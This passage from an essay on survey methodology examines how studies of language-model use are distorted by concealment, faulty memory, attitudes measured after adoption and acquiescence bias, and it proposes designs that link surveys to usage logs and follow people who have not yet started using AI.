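If men and women who use language models are equally likely to hide it, the gap between them shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio of men's rate to women's stays correct. For example, if 80% of men and 70% of women use the models and a fifth of the users in each group hide it, the reported rates are 64% and 56%. The gap falls from 10 points to 8, but the ratio is the same. If women are more likely to hide their use, the survey exaggerates the gap or creates one. This is plausible for students, because women in the UK worried more than men about being accused of cheating.

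At Middlebury, 89.0% of men and 78.6% of women said they used AI. For underreporting by women to explain this whole gap, 12% of female users would have had to hide their use, assuming the men answered honestly. That is possible. But to explain the gap in weekly use, 44% of the women who used AI every week would have had to deny it or report less frequent use. This is much harder to believe, so underreporting is unlikely to account for most of the gap in regular use.

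Underreporting could distort age gaps in the opposite direction. Students have more reason to hide AI use than older adults who are not in education, so surveys may understate how much more young people use it. Imas points out that people may overstate their use where employers encourage AI. Part of the rise in reported use among UK students could also come from greater honesty, because they have become less afraid of accusations over AI use.

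### What people remember

Even people with nothing to hide can misjudge how much they use a tool. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (2021), Parry, Davidson and colleagues combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use of phones, social media and other digital media. The average correlation was 0.38. Only 3 of 49 average estimates came within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. Memory error therefore has no usual direction that researchers could correct for.

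Errors of memory weaken correlations with self-reported use. Suppose that affinity for technology correlates 0.30 with actual LLM use, that self-reported use correlates 0.38 with actual use, and that errors of memory are unrelated to affinity. The correlation between affinity and self-reported use would then be only 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.11. Detecting it reliably would take about 600 people instead of 85, so researchers using a small survey could easily conclude that affinity has nothing to do with depth of engagement.

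The errors can also differ between measures of the same behaviour. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their own data. Most users were roughly right. Of those who weren't, nearly all overstated the time they spent, while about two-thirds understated how often they opened the app. If the same happens with chatbots, surveys will overstate the time people spend using them and understate the number of visits.

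Few studies have compared reported chatbot use with recorded use, and those are small. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), students solved an exercise with a chatbot available. Their self-reported usual use of such tools correlated at 0.35 with how often they used the chatbot during the exercise. That is close to the figure from Parry and colleagues, but the study is a weak test of how accurately students remember their use, because it recorded a single exercise rather than their normal use.

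In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 people. The participants underestimated how often they asked an LLM to judge or decide personal matters for them, and many were surprised by the results. Surveys that ask what people use LLMs for may therefore undercount some uses more than others.

The study of Prolific workers shows how forgetting can look like dishonesty. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68.4% of the 408 people who shared their ChatGPT histories had used it to help with a study at least once. If weekly users in the general survey had done so at the same rate, and nobody else had, the figure for all workers surveyed would be about 43%. The list experiment found 14%. People who share their histories may be unusual, but these 408 had also made about 1,750 submissions each on average, and only 13.5% of them had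 used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions. Someone who used it once, two years ago, may have forgotten, and a list experiment doesn't help people remember, though it can reduce embarrassment.

Start dates present the same difficulty. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey in which 56% of US students had used AI in 2023, while the figure for Middlebury, based on students' recollections, is about 40%. Adoption at Middlebury may have been slower, and the 40% leaves out students who later stopped. Some students may also have forgotten a first experiment and named the semester when they began using AI regularly. If women experimented for longer than men before using it regularly, such answers would make women appear to have started later than they did.

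People also misjudge what they would do, which matters for surveys about intentions. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would use AI for a set of simple tasks and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, and the second group used it for 47%. Having a chatbot at hand may have prompted people to use it, but most students also have one available on their laptops.

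### Opinions measured too late

Most surveys measure attitudes after people have started using LLMs, so a link between attitudes and use doesn't show which came first. Contractor and Reyes found, for example, that adoption was 4.8 percentage points higher in groups of students where the share who believed AI improved their ability to learn was 10 points higher.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that using AI can change both opinions and later behaviour within minutes. They randomly assigned people to complete two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had already used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less likely to think the tasks would be faster to do alone, although AI saved no time on average. In a survey, they would appear to use AI because they believed it was fast.

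Even a large survey can leave it unclear which of two related behaviors leads to the other. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Among daily AI users, 26% said they used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, says it is unknown whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

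Asking everything in one questionnaire can create links of its own. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others try to make their answers consistent. If such a habit accounts for a share s of the variation in each of two answers, and the true correlation between the two things is ρ, the survey will find

r = s + (1 − s) × ρ

If a general tendency to agree accounts for 20% of the variance in students' answers to each of two questions, two unrelated attitudes appear to correlate at 0.20, and a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.44. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) asked students how far they agreed that their university's AI rules were unclear and that they intended to conceal their AI use. Students who agree with most statements would score high on both, which could make it look as if unclear rules lead students to hide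 their use.

Three of the nine ATI statements are reversed, so a habit of agreeing raises the average score only a third as much as it would if all nine were worded in the same direction. Asking for the number of days on which someone used an LLM also reduces this effect, because the answer isn't a rating of agreement.

This shared error affects attitudes more than age or gender, which people report as facts. When a survey ranks predictors, attitudes can therefore look more important than age or gender partly because they were measured in the same way as use.

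### Designs that would do better

Researchers could measure attitudes before people have access to a tool. Dartmouth questioned 332 students before they arrived at college and plans to repeat its survey every year. The first answers can't be a result of using AI at college, so if the same students answer again, researchers could test whether their earlier opinions predict later use. But many had probably used chatbots at school, although 23% said no class there permitted AI. Younger pupils, or students about to receive a new tool, would provide a cleaner test.

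Linking survey answers to logs would remove most errors of memory. Pew Research Center (2025) did this for the general population by buying the browsing records of 900 US adults from a survey panel whose members had agreed to install tracking software. Another study of browsing histories, reported by PsyPost, found that AI sites made up less than 1% of most people's web visits, but that figure excludes chatbots opened as phone apps.

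Studies of chat logs also depend on volunteers, because people have to agree to share their logs. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who shared their chat histories were more likely to be single, had used the chatbots for longer and confided in them more. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model. By contrast, at the second stage of Sehgal and colleagues' study, 425 of the 767 people who had already shared their ChatGPT histories also shared their Prolific records, and they used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. But the 767 were only about a quarter of the people eligible for the original study. Researchers also need details about the users. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the complete histories of 36 US undergraduates, but without their age or gender.

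To learn who starts using LLMs, researchers need to follow people who have not yet used one. Suppose a university questions 5,000 new students and finds 500 who have never used an LLM. If 30% of these start within a year, researchers can compare the earlier answers of the 150 starters with those of the other 350. A difference between the groups, for example in the share who worried about cheating, would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If only half of the students answered again, the margin would be about 14 points. A one-line monthly question about whether they have used an LLM yet would date each start to within a few weeks.
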